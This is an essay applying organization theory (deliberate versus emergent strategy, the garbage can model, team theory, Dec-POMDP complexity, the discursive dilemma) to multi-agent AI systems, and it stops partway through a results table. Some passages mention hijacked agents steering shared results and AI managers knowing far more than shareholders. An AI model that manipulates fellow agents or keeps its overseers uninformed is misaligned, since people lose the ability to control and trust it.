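# Whether AI agents make an organization's choices more deliberate or more emergent

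## Deliberate and emergent choices, and the two predictions about AI agents

An organization can plan a choice or arrive at it without a plan. A board may decide in March to leave a market and be out of it by December. A firm may also drift out of the same market because its salespeople, one after another, found easier customers elsewhere, without anyone having decided to leave. Scholars have studied this difference for more than half a century, in governments, universities and companies where people did the work. Some organizations now give much of their work to AI agents, which raises the question of whether they will choose more as a single planner would, or whether more of their choices will be outcomes that nobody planned.

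An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools, such as those for running code or searching files. An AI organization is a group of agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) calls these collectives a partial analogue of human organizations. They divide work, hand over results and repeat routines as offices do, but prompts, stored memory and tool permissions hold them together rather than employment, trust and professional identity.

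An INSEAD working paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, goes further and argues the claim in its title. It takes an existing catalogue of failures from 1,642 traces (stored records of an agent's messages, tool calls and written reasoning) and sorts the failures almost perfectly into problems that organization science regards as universal. Categories this broad would fit most failures, so the result is only modest evidence for the claim, but it is enough to justify borrowing concepts from organization science.

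### Deliberate and emergent choice

The standard terms come from management research. Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, treat a strategy as a pattern in what an organization does and ask whether anyone intended it. They set three conditions for a perfectly deliberate strategy. First, before acting, the organization must have had intentions precise and concrete enough to leave no doubt about what it wanted. Second, nearly all the actors must have shared those intentions, either as their own or because they accepted them from leaders. Third, the organization must have achieved exactly what it intended, with no interference from markets, technology or politics.

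A perfectly emergent strategy is consistent action over time that nobody intended. If a plan fails and the organization's actions then show no pattern, the result is an unrealized intention rather than an emergent strategy. A single unplanned accident of timing is also not an emergent strategy, because it doesn't form a pattern.

Hardly any real strategy is entirely deliberate or entirely emergent, and Mintzberg and Waters name eight types between the two extremes. In a planned strategy, leaders formulate precise intentions and enforce them with controls. An entrepreneurial strategy is one leader's personal vision and can change when the leader does, while an ideological strategy rests on a vision that the members share. Among the mixed cases, an umbrella strategy has leaders set limits and let others decide what happens within them, while a process strategy has leaders control matters such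 as hiring and structure but leave the content of the work to others. An unconnected strategy is the pattern of one unit that acts independently, a consensus strategy forms when members converge by adjusting to one another, and an imposed strategy is forced on everyone by the environment.

An orchestrator that gives each AI agent a goal and a budget but leaves the method open is using something like an umbrella strategy, one of the mixed types. Proof that a plan existed therefore doesn't show how much of the outcome the plan determined.

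Treating an organization as a unitary rational actor means explaining its behaviour as if one mind were picking the best means to consistent ends. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) set out this model, which he found behind most writing on foreign policy, in order to criticize it. In the model, a nation has one set of goals, one set of perceived alternatives and a single estimate of what follows from each alternative. Allison argued that real governments are conglomerates of large organizations and political actors. He compared the analyst to someone who watches chess moves on a screen and naturally assumes that one player is following one plan. After several games, the watcher might suspect that organizations in a loose alliance are each moving their own pieces by routine, or that several players are bargaining over every move.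 Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, later concluded that his models need substantial reformulation, but the definition of the unitary actor is still precise enough to describe one extreme.

The garbage can process is at the other extreme, where problems, solutions, participants and occasions to decide come together largely because of when they arise. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), Cohen, March and Olsen expected this process in "organized anarchies" such as universities, which have unclear preferences, methods their own members poorly understand, and participants who come and go. Levine, in *in defense of institutions as "garbage cans"*, gives the example of a professor who consistently advocates a new position. The professor can propose it as the solution to whatever problem the next meeting takes up. If the meeting were held a week later,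 with different people and a different problem, the department might buy equipment instead.

An organization may fit neither of these pictures. One that runs on routines, like the alliance in Allison's chess game, is not a unitary actor, yet its behaviour may depend very little on timing. Evidence against the first picture is therefore not automatically evidence for the second.

### The prediction of a single mind

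One prediction is that AI organizations will act more like a unitary actor than human bureaucracies do, for three reasons. Agents can write out a plan before they act, which makes their intention explicit. They can all work from the same objective, with no careers or departments to defend. And software can store every message and action, so whoever acts next can see what the organization decided and why.

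The fullest statement is *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel imagines a Google in which copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. The copies set every product's strategy and review every change to the code. Patel expects such a firm to have no principal-agent problem, meaning that no employee would put other interests ahead of the firm's, and to run much more as "the product of a single mind". A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialized copies and reabsorb what they learned, and it might evaluate a thousand alternative strategies before a large decision. The copies would communicate through the models' internal representations instead of words, with almost no miscommunication, and the firm would preserve all its tacit knowledge.

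Patel gives this only a 25% chance of being roughly right, and he is writing about future systems that can do basically anything a human can. Two passages in his essay also weaken the idea of a firm run by a single mind. He accepts that internal planning needs an outside check, which profits and losses now provide, because a very large firm's planning can diverge from market realities. He also leaves open whether the centre would plan everything or run an evolutionary process on its departments, giving more capital and computing power to those that perform well. The second arrangement is what Mintzberg and Waters call a process strategy, because someone designs the selection process but nobody chooses its results. Patel also expects the principal-agent problem to get worse between AI managers, who would know everything, and shareholders, who would know roughly nothing.

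The argument from shared objectives is older than language models. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software copies of human brains. Every copy made from the same saved state starts with the same motives and loyalties. Testers could learn what those loyalties were by putting copies through staged situations and inspecting their software. Copies with different experiences might come to value different things, so Shulman proposed deleting each copy after a short period of work and replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved state. An organization could staff a bureaucracy, army or police force this way without its members' values diverging. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

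In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson grants that copies of one well-trained worker would find it easier to share values and could coordinate "a bit better". But he writes that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", since many other things influence whether people act together. Parts of a large system that adapt to different local conditions may also come to differ in their values, and finding and removing the differences might be expensive. Resetting every copy to one saved state also has a drawback, because the copy that does best on the average task may be much worse than a specialist at each particular task, and there may be no easy way to merge what the specialists have learned.

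Hanson and Shulman disagree about size and scale, and both argue from what software copying would permit, since neither had such an organization to observe. Hanson's point about coordination is the strongest objection to the first prediction because it holds even if the copies fully share an objective. Sharing an objective removes one cause of unplanned outcomes, but two copies with the same goal can still hold different information, duplicate work or undo each other's changes.

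### The prediction of unplanned outcomes

The rival view, which also starts from copied agents, is that many fast agents responding to one another will produce outcomes that nobody planned and that depend on timing. Different writers have contributed different parts of this argument.

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI agents the familiar finding that as a firm grows, the possible paths of communication multiply and coordination takes up more of the effort. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The paper also describes systems of agents as considerably easier to manipulate than a single model, because control is spread out and one defective component can affect the rest. A single faulty or hijacked agent may therefore turn the result away from what the others intended.

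If agents answer one another within seconds, they are harder to supervise. A supervisor who checks once an hour finds a long chain of actions, each a reply to the one before, and can correct them only afterward. Speed also means more events happen at nearly the same time, in an order nobody has fixed. Ten messages can arrive in more than 3.6 million different orders. Most of these differences will be harmless, but if two agents revise the same document, each building on what it finds there, the result may depend on which opened it first. This dependence on order links a group of AI agents to the garbage can model, even when every agent has clear instructions.

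The best-developed account of interaction is Liu's. Agents lose context when one hands work to another. They treat a compressed summary as authoritative, repeat one another's errors and "manufacture consensus". A reviewing agent that runs on the same model as the writing agent may well miss the same mistake, and its approval then looks like a second opinion. Liu gathers the costs of passing work along under the name contextual transaction cost. For a single event *e* in a trace the cost is a weighted sum of six burdens:

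$$\text{cost}(e) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i \, x_i(e)$$

The six *x* terms are message length and delay, handoffs between agents, compression loss, drift in meaning, verification work and governance overhead. Each weight *w* sets how much its term counts. Adding agents is worthwhile only if the gains from specialization, parallel work, diversity and checking exceed the added context costs, computing costs and governance risk.

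Compression and drift are most directly relevant to deliberate choice. They describe how far the instruction the last agent acts on has moved from the one the first agent wrote. If each handoff preserved 95% of what matters in an instruction, an illustrative figure, about 60% would be left after ten handoffs, and the last agent might be faithfully carrying out something no one asked for.

Liu tested the theory on 8,000 synthetic tasks across seven ways of organizing agents, and on traces from real language-model agents. Arrangements that imitate human organizations often did worse when they added handoffs that lost information or discussion among agents that make the same errors. Arrangements where all agents worked from a durable shared state did better. These results partly support both views. Context does get lost between agents, as the rival view expects, but the loss depends on a design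 that engineers can change. The studies measured efficiency, a combination of quality, success and cost, which cannot show whether anyone intended the results.

The rival prediction also combines the claim that a result is unplanned with the claim that it depends on timing, but the first can be true without the second. Ten agents that share a blind spot will reach the same unintended result in whatever order they speak.

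### How deliberate human organizations are

Both predictions compare AI organizations with human ones, and human organizations are less deliberate than their charts suggest. For *Moving off the Map*, Ruthanne Huising (2019) followed employees who were mapping how their own company worked, as a first step towards redesigning it. They had assumed that someone had purposively designed the company, but learned from the maps that its members continuously produced it through their dealings with one another. In an article for managers, *Can you know too much about your organization?*, Huising (2019) described the alternative to a deliberate strategy as "years and years of patches, workarounds, political truces, and shadow systems".

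In *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (2025), the management scholar Ethan Mollick retells the study's best-known scene. The teams had discovered processes whose outputs nobody used, semi-official ways of getting things done, and work duplicated in several places. Some employees hoped that one or two people at the top knew about all this. When one manager took the chief executive through the map, the chief executive put his head on the table and said that things were even worse than he had imagined. Huising comments that the chief executive's grasp of his company's operations had been imaginary.

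The evidence comes from only six project teams, according to a *Harvard Business Review* summary reproduced in Syscoi's blog post *Moving off the Map* (2024), and almost half of the participants later left their careers as managers. Companies that set up a team to redesign their operations probably have more disorder than most, so the study doesn't show how common such disorder is. It does show that a working company can look planned to nearly everyone in it, including its chief executive, while much of its operation is emergent. Mollick himself warns against taking the garbage can view too far, since organizations have structures and decision-makers that matter.

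Mollick's essay is only sometimes relevant to AI organizations because he asks a different question. He wants to know whether AI agents must understand a company's tangled processes to be useful in it, or whether they can find their own way once they are shown what good output looks like. The "bitter lesson" of his title is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with enough computing power tend to beat systems with human expertise built in. Agents might work well in a garbage can without making anyone's choices more deliberate. For example, an agent could produce the sales report a manager asked for by a route that nobody had chosen.

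One detail in the essay bears on the first prediction. Mollick gave the same charting task to two agents of 2025. Manus, whose makers had written detailed instructions for it by hand, began with a to-do list, as it always did. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had trained on the quality of final results, worked without a to-do list or a script. In a follow-up task, ChatGPT agent produced a working spreadsheet, while Manus's had errors. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that an explicit plan is a choice of the agent's designers, and that training for results doesn't guarantee one.

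### Four signs of a deliberate choice

Whether an outcome is deliberate or emergent depends on whose intention counts. In Xian and colleagues' comparison of firms and agent systems, management sets a firm's goals, while the user or the provider sets an agent system's goals. An orchestrator may rewrite the user's request before passing it to the other agents. If they carry out the rewritten version exactly, the outcome is deliberate for the AI organization but unintended by the user.

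Four signs distinguish deliberate choices from emergent ones. The first three follow Mintzberg and Waters's conditions, and the fourth comes from the garbage can model.

1. An intention existed beforehand. It has to predate the action and be specific enough for the outcome to have contradicted it. "Improve the product" fits almost anything that happens next. An explanation that an agent writes afterwards does not count.
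2. The agents that acted shared the intention. They may have accepted it from an orchestrator, but it must have reached them and guided what they did. Running on the same model is no proof, since two copies with different instructions or different information can work towards different ends.
3. The outcome matched the intention. Allison's chess watcher shows why this needs the first two signs beside it: coherent moves can come from several players with no common plan.
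4. The outcome would survive a change in the order of events. For human organizations this is a thought experiment. With AI agents an experimenter can often restore a saved state and run the work again with the messages in another order.

For the fourth sign, the relevant changes are those that the plan treated as unimportant, because a plan can make order matter on purpose, as when a buyer decides to take the first supplier that replies. Language models may also give different answers to the same input, so an experimenter needs to run each order several times before attributing a difference to timing. An outcome can also pass this test but fail the others, as the outcome from the ten agents with one blind spot would. Many real cases will show some of the signs in part, and they belong among the mixed types.

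None of the four shows whether a choice was good. An organization can carry out a foolish plan exactly, and emergent outcomes can serve people well. Hanson's alternative to shared values, for example, was property rights, contracts and trade, through which people have long coordinated without a common plan. The four don't show whether conduct is good either. Shulman thought that a government staffed with uniform copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create a permanent totalitarianism, and either would be thoroughly deliberate.

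A record does not make a choice deliberate either. Liu points out that traces make agents' routines unusually visible, such as a sequence of planning, retrieval, solving and checking that recurs from task to task. A trace establishes that the routine exists. It may also contain a plan, which helps establish the first sign, but even a complete record may not show why an agent acted as it did. Accurate minutes of the university meeting where the professor finally got the new position would not change the fact that the decision depended on who was in the room that week.

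## What theory says about agents with one objective

Patel, Shulman and Hanson argue informally about agents that share an objective. Economists and computer scientists have studied the same case mathematically since the 1950s. Their models leave out careers, rivalry and deception, so conflicting interests cannot explain any coordination problem that remains.

### One payoff, different information

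In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, the economist Jacob Marschak (1955) proposed starting the mathematical study of organizations with a particularly simple kind, the team. Marschak and Radner (1958) developed the idea into team theory in draft chapters of their *Economic Theory of Teams*. In this theory, the members of a team all want to maximize the same payoff, but they know different things and control different actions.

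Let *x* stand for everything relevant that the members are unsure about, such as demand, prices or the location of a fault. They agree on how probable each value of *x* is. Member *i* observes only a part of it, written η<sub>i</sub>(*x*), and acts by a rule δ<sub>i</sub> that turns this observation into an action. The team's problem is to choose all the rules in advance so as to maximize the expected payoff:

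$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n} \; E\big[\,u(\delta_1(\eta_1(x)),\dots,\delta_n(\eta_n(x)),\,x)\,\big]$$

The payoff *u* has no subscript because all members share it. The only difference from an individual's decision is that each action must depend on one member's information instead of everyone's.

A game with two coins shows how much this matters. Two agents each toss a fair coin that the other can't see. Each must then name the other's coin, and the team scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. They succeed a quarter of the time by guessing at random, but half the time if each names what its own coin shows, because both are then right whenever the coins match. Without messages, no rule can do better. An agent can't learn anything about the other coin from its own, so each is right exactly half the time whatever it does, and both can't be right more often than either one is.

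Naming the opposite of one's own coin works equally well, since both agents are then right whenever the coins differ. But if one agent names the face its own coin shows and the other names the opposite of its own, the team never scores, because the first is right only when the coins match and the second only when they differ. The agents have the same objective, and each uses a rule that would be optimal if both used it, but they fail every time because they settled on different conventions.

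If each agent tells the other what it sees, they always succeed, which raises the expected score from 1/2 to 1. The exchange is therefore worthwhile if the two messages together take less than 1/2 off the score. A single message doesn't improve the team's chances, because its receiver is certain to be right but its sender still has only an even chance, and the team needs both to be right. Suppose each message takes 0.1 off the score. The team then expects to score 0.5 if both agents stay silent, 0.8 if both send messages and 0.4 if only one does. An agent that expects its partner to stay silent does best to stay silent too, even though both want the same thing and would gain from a full exchange. To reach the better outcome, they need a rule that covers both of them at once, which is the kind of rule that team theory looks for.

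### Planning over many steps

Most of the work that organizations give to AI agents takes many steps, and each action changes what the agents see next. The standard model of such work is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step the world is in some state, and each agent receives its own observation, which may be incomplete or wrong. Each agent picks an action based on everything it has observed so far. The actions together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward, which the whole team shares. A joint plan gives every agent an action for every sequence of observations it might receive.

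Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best joint plan is NEXP-complete even for two agents, when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. The result holds even when the two agents' observations, put together, would reveal the state of the world completely. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a hypothetical machine could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly, and the NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. No algorithm can solve all instances of such a problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. This limit is proved, whereas many results about hard problems rest on an unproved conjecture. If NEXP is larger than the class of problems that ordinary machines can solve in exponential time, as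 theorists generally believe, then the worst cases take longer than exponential time.

The proof shows where the difficulty comes from. In a shorter conference version, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) built a planning problem out of a tiling puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether a square board of a given size can be covered with certain types of tile, given rules about which types may lie next to each other. In the planning problem, the environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its own square without knowing the other's. The team loses a point if the two answers couldn't belong to one correct tiling, for example because the agents named different tiles for the same square. The agents can be sure of losing nothing only if both work from the same correct tiling of the entire board. Twenty binary digits can specify a board with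 about a million squares on each side, but the tiling must cover more than a trillion squares.

If the agents could tell each other which squares they had, they would need only two tiles that fit together in those two places. Without messages, the plan has to settle in advance what each agent does in every situation, and each choice has to fit whatever the other agent might be doing. A single agent with poor sensors also has a great many possible plans, but it can keep a running estimate of the state and choose the best action for that estimate. An agent in a team can't do this so easily, because the value of its action depends on its partner's action, which depends on observations it hasn't seen and on a rule the planner is still choosing.

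Finding a plan that is guaranteed to be close to the best is also hard in general. However, these are worst-case results, and many practical problems have structure that makes them much easier. The theorem applies to human teams too, so it gives no reason to think AI organizations will coordinate worse. It does weaken the idea that an organization picks the best means to its ends, because more computing power helps little when the difficulty grows exponentially.

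The difficulty of finding the best plan has less to do with whether choices are deliberate. In Bernstein and colleagues' model, one planner works out the rules for every agent before anyone acts. A team that follows a mediocre plan still has a shared prior intention and may carry it out exactly. An orchestrator that writes a workable plan instead of the best one can therefore make an organization's choices deliberate, even if they aren't optimal.

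### When a team becomes a single agent

The best mathematical support for the prediction that agents with one objective act as a single mind is *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002). Pynadath and Tambe added messages to the Dec-POMDP, with a penalty for sending them, and studied how hard it is to find the best plan under different conditions. The team members in their model have no goals of their own.

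When the agents can communicate without penalty, no plan does better than telling one another everything they observe at every step. Agents that share everything can match any plan that involves sharing less, because each can work out what the others would have said under that plan and act as it would have acted then. Once the agents share everything, they all have the same history, and the team's problem becomes that of a single agent that receives every observation and chooses every action.

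The table shows how hard it is to find the best plan in each case. Problems in P, the easiest class, can be solved in polynomial time. PSPACE covers problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains P and NP, and NEXP contains all three.

| | Each agent sees the full state | Only together do the agents see the full state | Even together they see only part of it | The agents see nothing |
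|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Messages at a cost | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

Free messages make no difference in the outer columns, because the agents have nothing to tell one another. In the middle columns, they make the problem only as hard as planning for a single agent. The left-hand column may be the most useful to someone designing an AI organization, because agents that can all see the whole relevant state can coordinate without reporting to one another. This fits Liu's finding that agents did better when they worked from a durable shared state. However, a shared folder gives an agent the full state only if the folder holds everything that matters and the agent reads it. Even problems in P can be impractical to solve, because the number of states may be enormous.

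The equivalence between a team and a single agent also depends on the assumptions that every message arrives instantly and without error, that every agent remembers everything, and that all the agents know these conditions hold. Pynadath and Tambe acknowledge that this is rarely the case in real settings.

### Why messages between AI agents are not free

Sending text from one AI agent to another takes almost no computation, but reading it and acting on it take more. Suppose ten agents each produce 20,000 words of notes and results in an hour. To share everything, each agent would have to read 180,000 words from the others every hour, and the ten together would read 1.8 million. *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm* (Radner) uses the term "costly rationality" for the costs of observing, communicating and computing, and all three apply here. A language model also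 has a context window, which limits how much text it can consider at once. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) compares this limit to the limited attention and memory of human decision-makers, which organization theorists have long treated as a reason to divide work.

Agents usually respond by sending summaries, which lose information. Messages can also be delayed, so an agent may act before reading one that would have changed its decision. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier method that finds the best plan when agents share what they know every *K* steps. The number of states it must consider grows doubly exponentially with *K*. Such a number might be 4 when *K* is 1, 256 when *K* is 3 and more than four billion when *K* is 5. Agents that rarely report to one another may therefore be much harder to plan for than agents that report slightly late.

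In terms of this theory, Patel's expectation that copies would exchange internal representations was a prediction that communication would take almost no time or effort. Such exchanges would reduce the loss of information between agents, but each copy would still have to process what it received, and a firm of 30,000 managers would produce a great deal of information.

When messages cost something, the team has to decide which ones are worth sending. Pynadath and Tambe compared two existing rules for announcing that the team has reached a goal. Under one, an agent tells the others as soon as it knows. The other, from a system called STEAM, weighs the cost of the message against the cost of letting the others carry on needlessly:

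$$\tau \cdot C_{mt} > C_c$$

Here τ is the probability that some agents notice the goal has been reached while others don't, *C*<sub>mt</sub> is the cost if that happens, and *C*<sub>c</sub> is the cost of the message. If an agent has fixed a fault, and there is a 20% chance that others will waste work worth 10 looking for it, a message costing 1 is worth sending. The analysis showed that STEAM tended to send unnecessary messages in a significant range of settings, even though the second rule looks sensible. Calculating exactly whether to send this one message requires considering every possible sequence of states and observations, which is impractical for most real problems. An efficient team might leave some members unaware that the work is finished, because telling them would cost more than their wasted effort.

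Some designers restrict communication on purpose. Waites built a system for writing documents in which one agent drafts, a second checks the draft against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. In 474 tasks, the checking agent classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. Waites argues that an evaluator who knows the sources finds it hard to judge independently how well a draft brings them together. The theorem that sharing everything is best doesn't rule out a benefit from this restriction, because it concerns ideal agents, which can always ignore information that doesn't help them, while a language model's judgment may shift because of what it has read. The results don't show whether the restriction helped, since Waites didn't run the same tasks with the sources open to every agent.

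### Two copies and two tasks

Agents can fail to coordinate even when they share their motives and ways of reasoning, as they would under Shulman's proposal to staff an organization with copies from one saved state. Suppose two copies face two tasks, A and B, and the team succeeds only if each copy takes a different one. If both copies read the same instructions and follow the same fixed rule, they choose the same task and always fail. Their shared objective doesn't determine which copy should take which task, because both assignments are equally good.

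If each copy instead picks A with probability *p*, independently of the other, they split the tasks with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

This probability is largest when *p* is 1/2, so even copies that each toss a fair coin succeed only half the time. Copies given different roles, such as "worker 1 takes A, worker 2 takes B", succeed every time. The gap widens as the number of copies and tasks grows. Ten copies choosing at random among ten tasks cover all ten about once in 2,750 attempts.

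Messages alone don't solve the problem. Suppose both copies follow fixed rules and write to each other at the same moment. Both write "I'll take A", see the clash and then write "Then I'll take B". Each always receives the same message it sent, so they keep making the same choice. Something has to make them different, such as a name, a private piece of information, a random draw or the order in which they act. If each copy chooses by tossing a coin, and both can see when they have clashed and toss again, they have a 99.9% chance of splitting the tasks within ten rounds.

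Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies of the same model can pick different tasks. But they may strongly favor one task. If two copies each take the task listed first 90% of the time, they pick different tasks in only 18% of attempts. Experimenters have seen copies of one model make the same choice.

Being identical helps agents when they all have to make the same choice. In the game with two coins, copies would at least adopt the same convention, and copies that must all save their work under one filename may choose the same name without discussion. Dividing work requires copies to act differently, which an orchestrator can easily arrange by assigning the parts. The success then comes from the assignment, which someone had to make and any group of competent agents could have followed. If the copies divide two tasks by a coin toss instead, the result is only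 partly deliberate, because the team intended to get both tasks done but chance decided which copy did which.

### Three reviewers and one contradiction

Even agents that share an objective and know their roles may judge the same facts differently. If they vote to reach one decision, the conclusions they adopt as a group can be logically inconsistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

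Suppose an AI organization will release a software update if and only if the update fixes a fault and is secure. Three reviewing agents accept this rule and want only good releases.

| | Does it fix the fault? | Is it secure? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each reviewer's are consistent. By two votes to one on each question, the organization concludes that the update fixes the fault, that it is secure, and that it shouldn't be released. Yet every reviewer accepts the rule that an update must be released if it fixes the fault and is secure.

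In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of individual judgments, gives all members equal weight, and settles every question in the same way from the members' answers to that question alone. In *Group Agency* (2011), they concluded that a group can be an agent in its own right, with beliefs and aims it acts on consistently. To be one, it must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject, so its judgments still depend on its members' judgments, but not question by question.

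A shared objective is therefore not enough to make agents act like a single mind. The three reviewers share an objective but still disagree about facts, so an organization has to build consistency. The reviewers could try to remove the disagreement by pooling their evidence, as the theorem about free messages suggests, but language models may still reach different judgments from the same evidence.

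An AI organization could let one agent decide instead of holding a vote. This restores consistency, but it gives up equal weight and loses the other agents' checks. If each reviewer is right about a question 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time. If the reviewers are copies that always make the same mistakes, a majority is no more accurate than a single copy, though the copies also never contradict one another.

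The organization could also vote only on the two premises and derive the decision from them. In the example, it would then release the update against the judgment of two of its three reviewers. With the same figure of 70%, voting on the premises releases an update that fixes the fault and is secure about 61% of the time, compared with 49% if the reviewers vote directly on the release. When an update fixes the fault but is insecure, voting on the premises releases it 17% of the time, compared with 11% for the direct vote. A designer who fears a bad release more than a missed good one might reasonably prefer the direct vote, even though the stored reasons may then contradict the decision.

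An organization that insists on staying consistent with its earlier decisions can reach opposite decisions from the same agents' judgments, depending on which question it asks first. If the orchestrator asks the reviewers about the fault and then about security, both pass and the update goes out. If it asks about the release first, the answer is no. When it then asks about the fault, the answer is yes, so to stay consistent the organization must treat the update as insecure, although two of the three reviewers think it's secure. Complete records make this consistency easier to enforce, so they could strengthen the effect of order unless someone sets the order for a good reason.

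### Team theory and the garbage can

The economist Robert Gibbons (2003), in *Team theory, garbage cans and real organizations*, called team theory and the garbage can model "polar-opposite conceptions" of how organizations decide. In a later essay, *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons, 2019), he argued that team theory leaves out conflicts of interest. Herbert Simon, whose work Gibbons considers similar in spirit to team theory, asked how an organization can become more rational than its members, who have limited time and attention. James March, one of the creators of the garbage can model, asked why organizations seem less rational than their members, and found much of the answer in these conflicts. People slant the information they pass on, and those who receive it allow for the slant. Gibbons thinks an organization can be both more and less rational than its members,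 but he finds March's question more useful for understanding real ones.

If AI agents share an objective, March's question matters less and team theory becomes a better guide than it was for human firms. Gibbons describes a model by Michael Powell in which firms limit the flow of information because their members would otherwise spend effort trying to influence whoever is in control. Such limits would be unnecessary for agents with no interests of their own. But Waites keeps similar limits because he doesn't assume that each agent is reliable. An orchestrator that divides up a task may also leave agents pursuing only their own parts of it. A designer who doubts that the agents share an objective therefore has a reason to restrict the communication that would make them act as a single agent.

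Besides the difference in conflict, a team in Marschak and Radner's sense is the opposite of an organized anarchy in three respects: the payoff is explicit, the members know how likely each action is to produce each result, and the membership is fixed. Giving every agent the same written objective makes an AI organization more like a team only in the first respect. If the orchestrator starts and stops agents partway through a project, and nobody knows how likely a given change is to break the software, the organization still resembles an organized anarchy in the other two.

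## Simulations of garbage can decision-making, and what AI staff would change

The garbage can model has no payoff, unlike team theory, which looks for the best rules for reaching a payoff that every member shares. Cohen and colleagues drew on seven studies of universities and wrote a short computer program to find out what decisions result when people go wherever a decision looks closest. The program's details matter because critics later found that it behaves quite differently from the organizations Cohen and colleagues had described in words.

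### How the 1972 program works

In the verbal theory, four streams flow through an organization. Problems are whatever people inside or outside want it to deal with, from pay to a crisis in the news. Solutions are products that somebody already has and wants used. Cohen and colleagues call a computer, for example, "an answer actively looking for a question". Participants come and go as other demands on their time allow. Choice opportunities are occasions that call for a decision, such as signing a contract or filling a post. Each occasion is a garbage can into which participants throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time.

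The program has ten participants, ten choices and twenty problems, and it runs for twenty periods. One choice and two problems enter in each of the first ten periods, in an order drawn at random beforehand. The participants supply energy, which stands for time and effort, at a combined rate of 5.5 units a period. The program represents solutions only as a coefficient of 0.6 for how easily the organization finds them. It multiplies all energy by this coefficient, which leaves 3.3 effective units a period, or 66 over the whole run.

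Every problem in a run requires the same amount of energy, which is 1.1 units under a light load, 2.2 under a moderate load and 3.3 under a heavy one. Solving all twenty would take 22, 44 or 66 units, so in principle there is just enough energy to solve them all even under the heaviest load.

The program makes choice *j* in the first period *t* in which the energy spent on it covers the needs of the problems attached to it:

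$$\sum_{s \le t} \sigma\, E_j(s) \;\ge\; \sum_{k \in P_j(t)} r_k$$

Here *E*<sub>j</sub>(*s*) is the energy that participants put into the choice in period *s*, σ is the coefficient of 0.6, *P*<sub>j</sub>(*t*) is the set of problems attached to the choice in period *t*, and *r*<sub>k</sub> is the energy that problem *k* requires. Energy spent on a choice stays there, so the left side never falls, while the right side drops as soon as problems move elsewhere.

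In each period, the program assigns each participant to the one choice, among those open to them, that was closest to being made at the end of the previous period. The closest choice is the one with the smallest gap between energy needed and energy spent. The program assigns problems by the same rule.

Two structures limit this movement. The access structure determines which problems can go to which choices, and the decision structure does the same for participants. Each can be unsegmented, hierarchical or specialized. In an unsegmented structure, every choice is open to every problem or person. In a hierarchical structure, the most important choices are open only to the most important problems or people. In a specialized structure, each problem or person belongs to a single choice. Cohen and colleagues also varied whether important people had less energy than others, the same amount or more.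 Three loads, three access structures, three decision structures and three distributions of energy give 81 kinds of organization. They ran each with two entry orders for choices and two for problems, for a total of 324 simulated cases.

### A choice that solves nothing

Suppose a department's members together supply one effective unit of energy per period, and each problem requires three units. The department has to choose a new head, and three problems have become attached to this choice: a quarrel over teaching loads, a shortage of rooms and a gap in the budget. The choice therefore needs nine units, but after three periods it has received only three.

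In the third period another choice opens, about buying equipment, with one problem of its own. The equipment choice is only three units short, so in the fourth period the program moves all the members and all three problems to it. The choice of a head now has no problems attached and needs no units, and three have already been spent on it, so the department gets its new head. But the quarrel, the room shortage and the budget gap are now attached to the equipment choice, which needs twelve units. If a third choice opens in the fifth period with one new problem, the same thing happens in the sixth, and the department has then made two decisions without solving any of its five problems.

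Cohen and colleagues call this a decision by flight. A decision by resolution solves the problems attached to it. A decision by oversight happens when a choice opens while the problems are attached to other choices and somebody has the energy to make it quickly. If some problems leave and the participants solve the rest, the program counts the choice as a resolution, which slightly overstates how common resolution is.

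If the equipment choice had never opened, the members would have finished in the ninth period with all three problems solved. The result therefore depended on when an unrelated matter came up, so it lacks the fourth sign of a deliberate choice, which is that the outcome would be the same if events happened in a different order.

### What the simulations produced

Across all the cases, the simulated organizations made nine of their ten choices on average but left 12.3 of their twenty problems unsolved. Only 40% of choices resolved any problem. The share depended on the load and on the access structure:

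| Load | Any problem can go to any choice | Hierarchical access | Each problem belongs to one choice | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 38% | 61% | 65% | 55% |
| Moderate | 4% | 27% | 60% | 30% |
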